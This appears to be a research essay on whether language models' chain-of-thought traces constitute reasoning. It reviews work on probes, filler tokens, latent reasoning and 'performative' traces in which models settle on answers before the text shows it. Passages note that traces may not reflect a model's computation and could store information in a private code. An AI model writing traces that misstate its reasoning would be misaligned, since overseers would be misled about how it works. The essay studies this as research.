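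The results also varied with the subject. For the same 8-billion-weight model, a probe trained on school-level word problems scored only 56% on logic problems, compared with 67% for a probe trained on logic. A probe trained on logic did better than 56% at ranking mathematical answers, but its scores were poor estimates of how often the answers were right. This may be a fault in the probes, but a general signal that a step was sound should carry over better between subjects. The researchers also only read the signal. If they had changed it and the model had then written "Wait" more or less often, that would be evidence that the signal regulates the model's work. Models have some of the information that a counterpart to Shea's feeling would need, but nobody has shown that they use it in that way.

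### Less demanding accounts

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from unconscious inference, which is marginal on Boghossian's approach. In one experiment they cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier for them to process. When they briefly saw q instead, p became no easier to process. If p and q were merely associated, each should have made the other easier to process.

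Inferences and associations also change in different ways. An association between two thoughts fades if one repeatedly occurs without the other, but good reasons alone won't remove it. An inference responds to evidence. If you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a "bare inferential transition" as a step from one mental representation to another that meets these conditions:

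- Both representations have a structure made up of distinct parts, as sentences do and pictures don't.
- A rule built into the system takes representations with the first structure to representations with the second.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

The rule must be logical, meaning that it applies whatever the representations are about. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will, if nothing interferes, go on to think that Bertha is a cow, and the same rule would take her from "red car" to "car". She doesn't need to represent the rule, so no regress begins. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a thinker with the rule built in thereby implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. They call a transition rich if the thinker is also disposed to endorse it by thinking "therefore", and bare if not. A logician who rejects modus ponens on theoretical grounds might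 still make bare transitions that follow it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe such rules as part of a system's architecture. On their definition, a rule belongs to the architecture if the system would follow it whenever nothing interfered. A rule learned in training and stored in the weights could therefore qualify, even though engineers use "architecture" to mean a network's layout, which they fix before training.

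Shea draws a broader distinction, described by Millière and Buckner, between content-specific and general computations. Content-specific computations work only for particular inputs and outputs, as when a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". General computations apply the same procedure, such as modus ponens, to any content.

These approaches treat the step from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" differently. Shea thinks a person can make this step directly, from a learned habit, and that it can feel reliable in the same way a logical step does. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, the person infers that x is a mammal only if she also represents that whales are mammals and applies a logical rule, so the direct step is not an inference. Much of a trace may consist of direct steps like this. If someone knows by heart that 95 minutes is 1 h 35 min and then adds this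 to 14:10 by a general method, it would be strange to say she hadn't reasoned just because she remembered the conversion.

Buckner sets a still lower standard for reasoning, which animals without language can meet. As Millière and Buckner summarise his view, a creature can reason without sentence-like representations or logical rules by judging how similar a situation is to others it knows, guided by rules of thumb that work well in its environment. A language model would meet this standard if general procedures that respond to the structure of its representations guided its steps, but not if it only activated memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

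### A network that learned to follow a chain

A large enough store of memorised patterns can produce the same behaviour as a general procedure, so researchers have looked inside networks to tell the two apart. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of 17 lines. A shorter one might look like this:

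```
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line asks for the value of w. To answer, the network has to get from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, and ignore the line about b. The chains had up to four steps, and the network had to answer at once, without writing a trace. It went through three phases during training:

| Training steps | Accuracy on new programs | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
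| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answered with some number or other |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rose to 56% | Tended to give the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rose from 56% to over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

A very good shortcut might also score 99.9%, so the researchers traced the number's route through the network. In the example above, they would run the network on a copy of the program that began with k = 8, transfer some of the resulting activations into a run on the original, and see whether the answer changed from 2 to 8. The transfer changed the answer at positions along the chain, from the number, through the variables that referred to it, to the question at the end. One component took part in both the second and third steps, as we would expect if the network were repeating the same operation.

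Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of general computation. They leave open whether the steps are bare inferential transitions, because it isn't known whether the network's representations have the required sentence-like structure. The network also kept its early shortcut for many programs with the answer on the first line, and the researchers could follow the number only partway through the longest chains. More importantly, Wu and colleagues trained the network only on this kind of program. Their result shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure from examples, but a model trained on ordinary text may not have learned one.

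### When knowledge interferes with logic

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied models trained on ordinary text, chiefly OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Medium. They prompted it with "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned C a higher probability than B as the next token. By altering activations, they identified a circuit, a set of components necessary and sufficient for the model's performance. Early layers favour B because the first premise contains "All A are B". Later components detect that B has occurred twice and suppress it, which leaves C.

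The circuit works for arbitrary letters, so it is general in Shea's sense. But suppressing a repeated term isn't the rule a logic student learns. The test also compared C only with B, so the model could pass by avoiding B. Kim and colleagues found that the same circuit was necessary and sufficient for the other valid forms of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. They also found similar suppression in newer models such as Llama and Qwen. They still conclude that the mechanism doesn't amount to abstract logic.

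One reason is that when the researchers replaced the letters with words, the circuit was still necessary, but components that carry knowledge about the world also affected the answer. For example, given "All pilots are people. All people are blond", a model should conclude that all pilots are blond. According to Millière and Buckner, knowledge about the world can override the circuit when it conflicts with the logical conclusion.

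People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call a content effect. They are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable, and they find it easier to test a rule about under-age drinking than a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), found that language models were also more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed. The models tended to be less confident about the problems people took longer to solve.

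Content effects therefore can't show that models don't reason, unless they show the same about people. They also aren't good evidence that models reason as people do, because models could have learned these biases from text that biased people wrote. A more informative comparison would look at cases where people and models accept a plausible conclusion that doesn't follow. Shea cites evidence that the invalidity of such a conclusion still affects people's confidence, as if they had registered the flaw. Researchers could use probes to look for a similar effect in models.

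### The case for imitation

Language models have trained on a great deal of reasoning written by people. A model that had learned only to continue such text would still produce traces that look like reasoning, so good-looking steps can't rule out mere imitation. The model may not even use the steps to reach its answer, since models can do well after training on invalid traces.

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that asking a model to think step by step constrains it to imitate worked solutions. The steps make a correct answer more probable because similar steps tend to come before correct answers in the training text. They define true reasoning as requiring abilities such as handling abstract variables, detecting inconsistencies and applying principles to problems with an unfamiliar structure. A model that adds three-digit numbers by writing out the carrying may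 just be copying a procedure. If so, they argue, it would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols, because it couldn't work out the rules for itself. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about explanations in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They imagine asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The answer mentions the battery and the engine oil and ends, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation", though the user hasn't described anything. Floridi and colleagues call this sentence a typical conversational move learned from the training data. In their view, models produce plausible hypotheses but don't test them without outside help.

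Models sometimes do better than people on tests of reasoning, but Floridi and colleagues don't think this refutes their view. A student who has seen enough worked solutions can solve a new problem in the same format without understanding it. They expect models, like this student, to fail when the format changes.

### Imitation and new problems

A language model's network computes probabilities for the next token. The only random step is choosing a token from those probabilities, and always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness. Floridi and colleagues therefore overstate the randomness when they describe the internal processes of language models as "entirely stochastic". The fact that the network learned by predicting text doesn't show how it computes the probabilities, because sometimes the best way to predict the next line of a calculation is to do the calculation. Drawing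 conclusions about how the network computes from that fact alone is called the redescription fallacy.

Wu and colleagues trained a network to predict answers, and it progressed from copying an early number to tracking what each variable stood for. That is close to one of the abilities that Shao and Cheng treat as a mark of true reasoning. Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, even if the steps barely resemble anything a person wrote.

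The imitation argument implies that models will do badly on problems unlike those in their training text. Recent mathematics counts heavily against this. In 2026, a model solved the unit distance problem, and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. Nobody had solved either problem before, so there was no solution to imitate. The models probably recombined familiar techniques, as defenders of the argument could point out, but mathematicians do this too. Something still had to select techniques that suited the problem and fitted together over a long proof. If imitation includes that ability, it no longer contrasts with reasoning in the way the imitation argument requires.

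Models still make mistakes that suggest they rely on memorised patterns. Millière and Buckner note that models capable of advanced mathematics can fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. These failures suggest that some of a model's steps are content-specific, but not that all of them are. The new mathematics and the evidence from inside networks together make it likely that the best models meet Buckner's lower bound. They may also make bare inferential transitions, though that depends on whether their representations have the right structure.

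The new proofs are weaker evidence about whether models meet Boghossian's condition. His imaginary creature goes straight from the axioms to Fermat's theorem, whereas a model that writes out a proof reaches its conclusion in small steps, each of which a person could see is right. By his standard, though, a series of small wired-in steps is no more an inference than one large one. Better evidence would be a model taking a step because it treated the earlier ones as supporting it, and withdrawing the step when it found that they didn't.

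## Do the words of the trace do the work, or only the extra computation?

When Ana's model writes that her journey takes 1 h 35 min, later forward passes can use that figure, and the model also gets more forward passes before it has to answer. Either effect could explain why traces improve answers. The words may be part of how the model reaches 15:45 if later passes use the figure, but a row of dots might have worked as well if only the extra passes help.

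### Why writing tokens adds power

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations one forward pass can do in sequence, and some problems need more. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them in pairs:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

A model that writes down the row after each swap only has to do one swap at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It can save layers by working in parallel, combining the first two swaps while it combines the next two, but doubling the list still adds another round of combining. Since the number of layers is fixed, the model should fail on a long enough list. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a widely accepted conjecture about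 which problems parallel computation can solve quickly.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on a version of this task that used arbitrary rearrangements of five items instead of swaps. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved the task well. To check whether the traces had helped only by giving the models more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same running results but didn't feed the predictions back in as input. Those models did not solve the task well, so the benefit came from feeding the results back in.

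Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit can compute with T simple logical operations, such as AND and NOT. In the proof, each forward pass carries out one operation. Attention retrieves the operation's inputs from the text, the network computes the output, and the model writes it as the next token. The next pass can use that value from its first layer onwards.

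In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), the gain depends on how trace length grows with input length, n. The table gives their results, which again assume standard conjectures, in plain terms.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that need few steps in sequence |
| Proportional to log n | Little more |
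| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as where the cups end up |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads its input. The cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track them. Transformers can simulate any computer program if the trace has no length limit, according to the review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

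These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, not what it will learn in training, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use somewhat idealised transformers. But they show that the text can provide more than extra computation. In the proofs, each token carries a result that later passes need, which a dot in its place would not. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots before its answer, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues think their theory explains why.

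### Text, activations or computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three hypotheses about what carries a model's reasoning:

- **The visible text.** Changing what a step says should change the answer, and equally long text without the relevant content shouldn't bring the same benefit. The model should settle on its answer only as the text gets there.
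- **The activations.** The model should often settle on an answer before the text shows it, and changing the right activations should change the answer even if the text stays the same. The text is at most a partial report, though it can sometimes influence what happens next.
- **Extra serial computation, whatever its form.** Other ways of spending the same amount of computation should bring most of the benefit.

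Comparing a model that writes a trace with one that doesn't can't separate these hypotheses, because it changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation all at once. Wang proposes six conditions instead. For Ana's question, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Let the model answer without intervening |
| Changed text | Replace "1 h 35 min" with "1 h 45 min" |
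| Control for the text | Put in equally long text that says nothing about the journey |
| Changed activations | Shift the activations that represent the journey time to 105 minutes, and leave the text alone |
| Control for the activations | Make an equally large change that has nothing to do with the journey time |
| Computation only | Give the model more forward passes or more attempts, without either targeted change |

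If the changed text led to an arrival time of 15:55, and the control text didn't, that would support the first hypothesis. The same pattern for the activations would support the second. If extra computation alone could match the gains from the targeted changes, the third would be the better explanation. To make that comparison, researchers would need changes that improve answers as well as ones that make them worse.

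Wang compared methods based on each hypothesis in three open models, keeping the amount of computation roughly equal. Adjusting the activations worked best on school mathematics, scoring 1.9 percentage points above the runner-up. Written traces led by 2.3 points on questions that required information from several documents, and extra sampling and search led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No method was clearly best at programming.

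These results are less independent than they look. Wang decided beforehand which hypothesis each task should favour and designed the setups to match. For the questions about documents, a written plan controlled what the system retrieved, so the text was bound to matter. The methods also overlap, because one way to use extra computation is to have the model answer many times and take a majority vote, and each answer normally comes with its own trace.

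In a more direct test, Wang either corrupted the text and preserved the activations that seemed to carry the answer, or preserved the text and removed those activations. Removing the activations did 4.9 points more harm on school mathematics, while corrupting the text did 1.9 points more harm on the questions about documents. Wang concludes that researchers should study activations by default, but allows that text or computation matters more in some tasks.

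That seems reasonable as advice about where to look. But the model uses activations both to produce every token of a trace and to read it, so the first two hypotheses are rivals only if the important information bypasses the text. In the cups example, both the activations and the text are necessary, because the activations do each swap and the text carries the result to the next one.

### Dots in place of steps

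If extra computation explains the gains from chain of thought, meaningless tokens should produce them too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task where they do. The model sees a list of multi-digit entries and must determine whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. The entries 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10.

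The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, with 34 million weights and four layers. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, it scored 66% when it had to answer at once, which was close to chance. With a row of dots before the answer, it scored 100%. The activations at each dot can hold the sum of one pair of entries, and a later layer can match that sum with a third entry that completes it. The model can process all the pairs in parallel.

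The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples had written traces instead, and those traces broke the problem into the same parallel parts. When it trained on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71%. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with filler on ordinary tests.

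Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, did better when dots, numbers in sequence or the alphabet came between the question and the answer. The best results for DeepSeek V3 were:

| Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
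| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% | 24% |
| The last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61% | 70% |
| A short system of equations | 31% | 61% |

Each row gives an example or description of that task's questions. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. The effect isn't universal, since another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letters and nothing on addition.

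Brauer and colleagues then took activations at the dots from the middle of the network and converted them into the tokens they came closest to predicting. For the question about tungsten and carbon, one atomic number tended to appear at the early dots and the other at later ones, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, which suggests that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

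They also took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They copied the activations at the dots from the model's run on one question into its run on the other. The answer to the first question typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the content of the activations at the dots affected the answer.

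Some of the benefit of a trace doesn't require meaningful text, since filler dots can provide it. But particular values in the activations made a difference, so the results with dots don't show that the form of the computation is irrelevant. They are at least as much evidence for hidden reasoning steps as for the value of extra computation alone.

Dots also can't do everything a trace can, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed and so can't carry a result from the last layers back to the first. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with many dots, a transformer can only solve problems in the same class as it could without a trace, though the dots probably let it solve more of that class. Dots let the model do more work in parallel but don't give it more steps in sequence, so they won't help if the list of swaps is long enough.

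The models in the 2026 experiments seem to work within this limit. On the equations, DeepSeek V3 went through the intermediate values at the dots in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task, but it suggests that dots spread out the computation of a single pass, while a written trace changes how the model does the computation.

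### Traces that belong to other problems

A stronger challenge to the view that the words matter comes from models trained on meaningful traces paired with the wrong problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace named a cell and its two distances, so a program could check whether every step was valid.

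Training on these traces gave much better results than training on solutions alone, but the models often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and better on kinds of maze they hadn't trained on. Reinforcement learning made the models' solutions more accurate without making their traces more valid, and the length of a trace had little to do with how much searching a maze required.

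The related paper *Position* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed high when training used either correct traces or swapped ones, and dropped only when it mixed the two. The paper suggests that the benefit comes from having a consistent pattern to learn, and that the meaning of the tokens may not matter.

These experiments show that a trace can help even if its steps aren't valid. They are weaker evidence that the meaning of a trace plays no role in large reasoning models. The maze models were small and were trained only on this one kind of task, with no English. Their answers were also long series of moves. Since each move goes back in as input, the model can track its position while it writes the answer, whatever the trace contains. A model that has to name the cup in fifth place after a hundred swaps gives a short answer, so it has to track the cups before it starts answering.

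Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group did the maze research, objects to calling intermediate tokens thoughts. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in one of its model's traces, as if the model had suddenly realised something. Valmeekam and colleagues reply that this assumes the tokens mean the same to the model as they do to us. They compare reading such phrases to taking a Rorschach test, in which people see meaning in inkblots.

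Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a trace may work like mumbling to jog your memory, where it hardly matters what you mumble. He hypothesizes that the tokens help the model retrieve something resembling a solution from what it learned in training. He doubts that models describe their steps before solving a problem, because he thinks this would be harder than guessing the solution.

For some problems, that has the difficulty backwards, because writing down the cups' positions after each swap is far easier than guessing where they end up, as the experiments by Li and colleagues show. Memory-jogging also doesn't explain why writing the running results worked when training on them as predictions didn't. Kambhampati may still be right about traces for easier problems or problems that resemble the training text.

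Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the company's models reason as a human would. He pointed Quanta Magazine to the published chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But the published text is a summary that two human experts rewrote with another model's help, so it can't show what the original tokens did. Even with the original text, one would need to change it and see what happened to the answer.

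The objection to the word "thoughts" is a sound warning, since a trace that reads like thinking may not express what the model thinks. But this isn't evidence that the model doesn't reason. Broome holds that no series of sentences is reasoning, so he could agree that the tokens aren't thoughts and still ask what the activations are doing.

### Reasoning in activations alone

Researchers can also remove the words. A method called Coconut feeds the last layer's activations back into the first layer as the next input, without the model choosing a token. A looped transformer does something similar by running its whole output through the same layers again.

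Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that models that carry activations forward need fewer rounds for some problems than models that write out their working. To add eight numbers, a model that writes its working might do seven additions, one after another. A model that carries activations forward could add four pairs in one round, two pairs in the next and the last pair in a third, if its activations have enough room to hold several results at once. A token can usually express only one result.

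Xu and Sato also prove that written traces have an advantage. Because a model picks tokens at random from its probabilities, it can run many random trials to estimate quantities that would take too long to calculate exactly. The text-free methods they studied are deterministic and can't do this. So neither medium is better for every task in their formal comparison.

The experimental results are mixed too. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on math word problems and compared written traces with Coconut, CODI and their own method, PLaT. PLaT can turn its activations into text for people to read, but it never feeds that text back into the part of the system that plans. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, with one attempt per question.

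| Model | Written trace | Coconut | CODI | PLaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.3% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 50.0% | 27.5% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 58.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 39.9% |

CODI did better than written traces in the two smaller models and slightly worse in the largest. On a version of the test with harder numbers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with written traces and 13.4% with CODI. But methods without text can be much faster. With GPT-2, writing a trace took about 26 forward passes per question, while Coconut and CODI took six.

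So models can solve multi-step problems without writing the steps down, which shows that not all their reasoning has to happen in text. But all three methods rely on written solutions for training. Coconut gradually replaces written steps during training, CODI learns to reproduce what a model does when it writes its steps out, and PLaT learns activations from which it can reconstruct the text. Models may need words to learn to reason, even if they don't need them afterwards. Kean and colleagues left open the same possibility for children. The models were also small and the problems mostly easy, so the results are little evidence of what the best reasoning models would lose without their traces.

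### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest how words can be useful without being true descriptions. They propose that a trace stores the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs to continue. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She might write down intermediate results, but she wouldn't need to record how she got them, and she could use abbreviations that only she understands.

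In symbols, with $S_0$ as the user's question and $M$ as the model:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the token to the end. Nothing else has to survive from one pass to the next. In practice, developers save the activations to avoid repeating work, but the model could always recompute them from the text. This also fits the experiments with dots, since the values at the dots come from the question and the model can recompute them at any time.

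Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how such a record differs from an explanation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a formula calculates each number from all the earlier ones. A program that calculates 42 this way needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but a reader who sees only those numbers can't tell which procedure produced them. A different program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

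The written numbers also don't have to mean what they seem to. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, adding 10 before it wrote each number and subtracting 10 when it read one back. It would work just as well, but anyone who read its output as ordinary numbers would be wrong at every step. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise store information that has nothing to do with reconsidering.

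The account explains how a trace can be indispensable even if it doesn't show how the model works. It fits the cups well, since the written row is exactly the information required for the next swap. It fits the swapped maze traces less well, because training a model to write about the wrong maze does little to make it store anything about the right one. Its trace probably works more like filler.

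A private code is possible, but that doesn't show that models use one. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on vast amounts of ordinary language may make models store information in words with their ordinary meanings. A model that has learned from millions of documents what tends to follow "1 h 35 min" can already use that phrase in its ordinary sense. Inventing another code would take extra computation and go against what the model has learned. For large language models, it therefore seems better to assume by default that the words keep their ordinary meanings, though reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve those meanings.

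### What would make the meaning matter

For the meaning of a trace to matter causally, it isn't enough for changes to the tokens to change the answer. They would do that in the shifted code too. The answer has to depend on what the tokens say, which researchers could test by editing a trace and letting the model continue:

1. Replace a step with different words that have the same meaning. If "1 h 35 min" becomes "an hour and thirty-five minutes", the model should still arrive at 15:45.
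2. Replace the step with one that says something else. If it becomes "1 h 45 min", the model should arrive at 15:55, unless it notices the conflict with the 95 minutes in the question.
3. Replace the step with filler of the same length. If the model needed what the step said, it should do worse or have to work the step out again.

Suppose a model wrote every journey time ten minutes too long and corrected for this without writing the correction down. It would fail the first test, because if its "1 h 45 min" were replaced with the true journey time, it would get 15:35. A model that used the trace only as filler would pass the first test but fail the second, since neither rewording the trace nor changing its content would affect the answer.

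The results so far suggest that models should pass all three when two conditions hold. The task has to need more sequential steps than one forward pass can do, so that intermediate results must go through the text, and the model has to interpret those results in their ordinary sense. Tracking a long list of swaps meets the first condition, and training on ordinary language makes the second likely. Ana's question may not meet the first, since a large model might well add 95 minutes to 14:10 in a single pass. The trace could then look like sound reasoning without contributing to the answer.

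Passing the tests would give the sentences the role of the pencil marks in Broome's example of adding up a long column of numbers, but it wouldn't make them the reasoning itself. If the model stored the same information in a private code, it could be reasoning in the same way, and we would be misreading its marks.

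## Does the model's answer take shape as the trace is written?

If writing a trace is reasoning, the model's view of the answer should depend on the steps. In the trace about Ana's train, the model might start with no view about whether she will be on time. It should favour "yes" once it has written 15:25, and "no" once it has corrected the arrival time to 15:45. A model that favoured "no" throughout could have written the same lines, so researchers have looked for ways to test what a model would answer at each point in the trace.

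### Three ways to track an answer

In forced answering, researchers cut the trace short, add text that closes it and begins the answer, and let the model continue. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer letter. This shows how the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point, but the interruption may produce a guess the model would not otherwise have made.

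Researchers can instead leave the trace alone and train a probe to predict, from the activations, the answer that the model will eventually give, whether right or wrong. An ordinary probe uses one token's activations, which may not carry the answer at every point in a long trace. An attention probe combines the activations from all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it gives the activations $h_j$ at token $j$ the weight

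$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

and predicts the answer from the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j h_j$. Training adjusts the list of numbers $q$, so the probe learns which tokens are informative.

Finally, a second language model can read the text so far and judge which answer it points to. Researchers tell the second model not to solve the question itself, and let it reply that the text doesn't point to an answer yet. Its accuracy measures how much the text reveals. If probes and forced answers identify the final answer long before the second model can, the first model had the information before the text showed it.

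### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that mostly requires recall, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

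On the easier questions, probes and forced answers identified the model's final choice far more often than chance from the start of the trace, while the reader could not. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option over 90% probability before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such traces performative. On the harder questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

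The researchers quantified this by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the trace and taking the difference between the slopes. A difference near zero means that the probe and the reader improved at about the same rate. The researchers also tested stopping the trace as soon as the probe was confident and using its prediction as the answer. The table combines the slopes with the results of stopping at 95% confidence, which come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company where most of the researchers work.

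| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and reader | Slope gap, forced answers and reader | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

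The slope gap compares rates of improvement rather than levels, so a probe that stayed the same distance ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. On MMLU-Redux the probe starts high and has little room to improve, so the gap mostly reflects the reader catching up. The gap differs much more between easy and hard questions for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the harder set is still about half its gap on the easier one.

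The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux and were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, so they may have missed some answers that the models reached early. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave the same ordering.

Whether the answer takes shape during the trace seems to depend on how hard the question is for the particular model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights), 64% to 73% for the other three, and 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out a question that R1 can answer from memory.

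### Do changes of course track changes of answer?

R1 was also asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and after it had gone through the options, the probe gave that answer a 90% probability. At step 38, R1 noted how the two versions differ. The text and the probe's prediction both switched to another option at about the same point, as we would expect if the step changed the model's view.

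To see how typical this was, Boppana and colleagues had the reader mark three kinds of inflection point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces qualified. These had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

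Inflection points are about twice as common in traces where the answer was less settled. But R1 still wrote about one every 50 steps when the probe was confident throughout, so the counts don't support Boppana and colleagues' stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

The timing is even less clear. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top prediction from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as at other times. On the harder questions they were not, and shifts were hardly more likely after an inflection point on either set. The pattern differed for GPT-OSS, and the results changed substantially with the window size and threshold. A trace with many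 inflection points is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure, but a particular "Wait" is poor evidence that its view changed at that moment.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. They tested three smaller reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence when it has to answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

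$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest jump by definition, so its size and what follows it are more informative than its existence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a standard set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace. Google's Gemma 4 model reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

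Before the boundary, many traces passed through what Scalena and colleagues call mid-guesses, answers the model would have given with some confidence at that point but later dropped. On the mathematics problems, traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without, and different attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same mid-guesses. This looks like a model trying out hypotheses, much as Ana's model would have answered "yes" while it had only 15:25 to go on.

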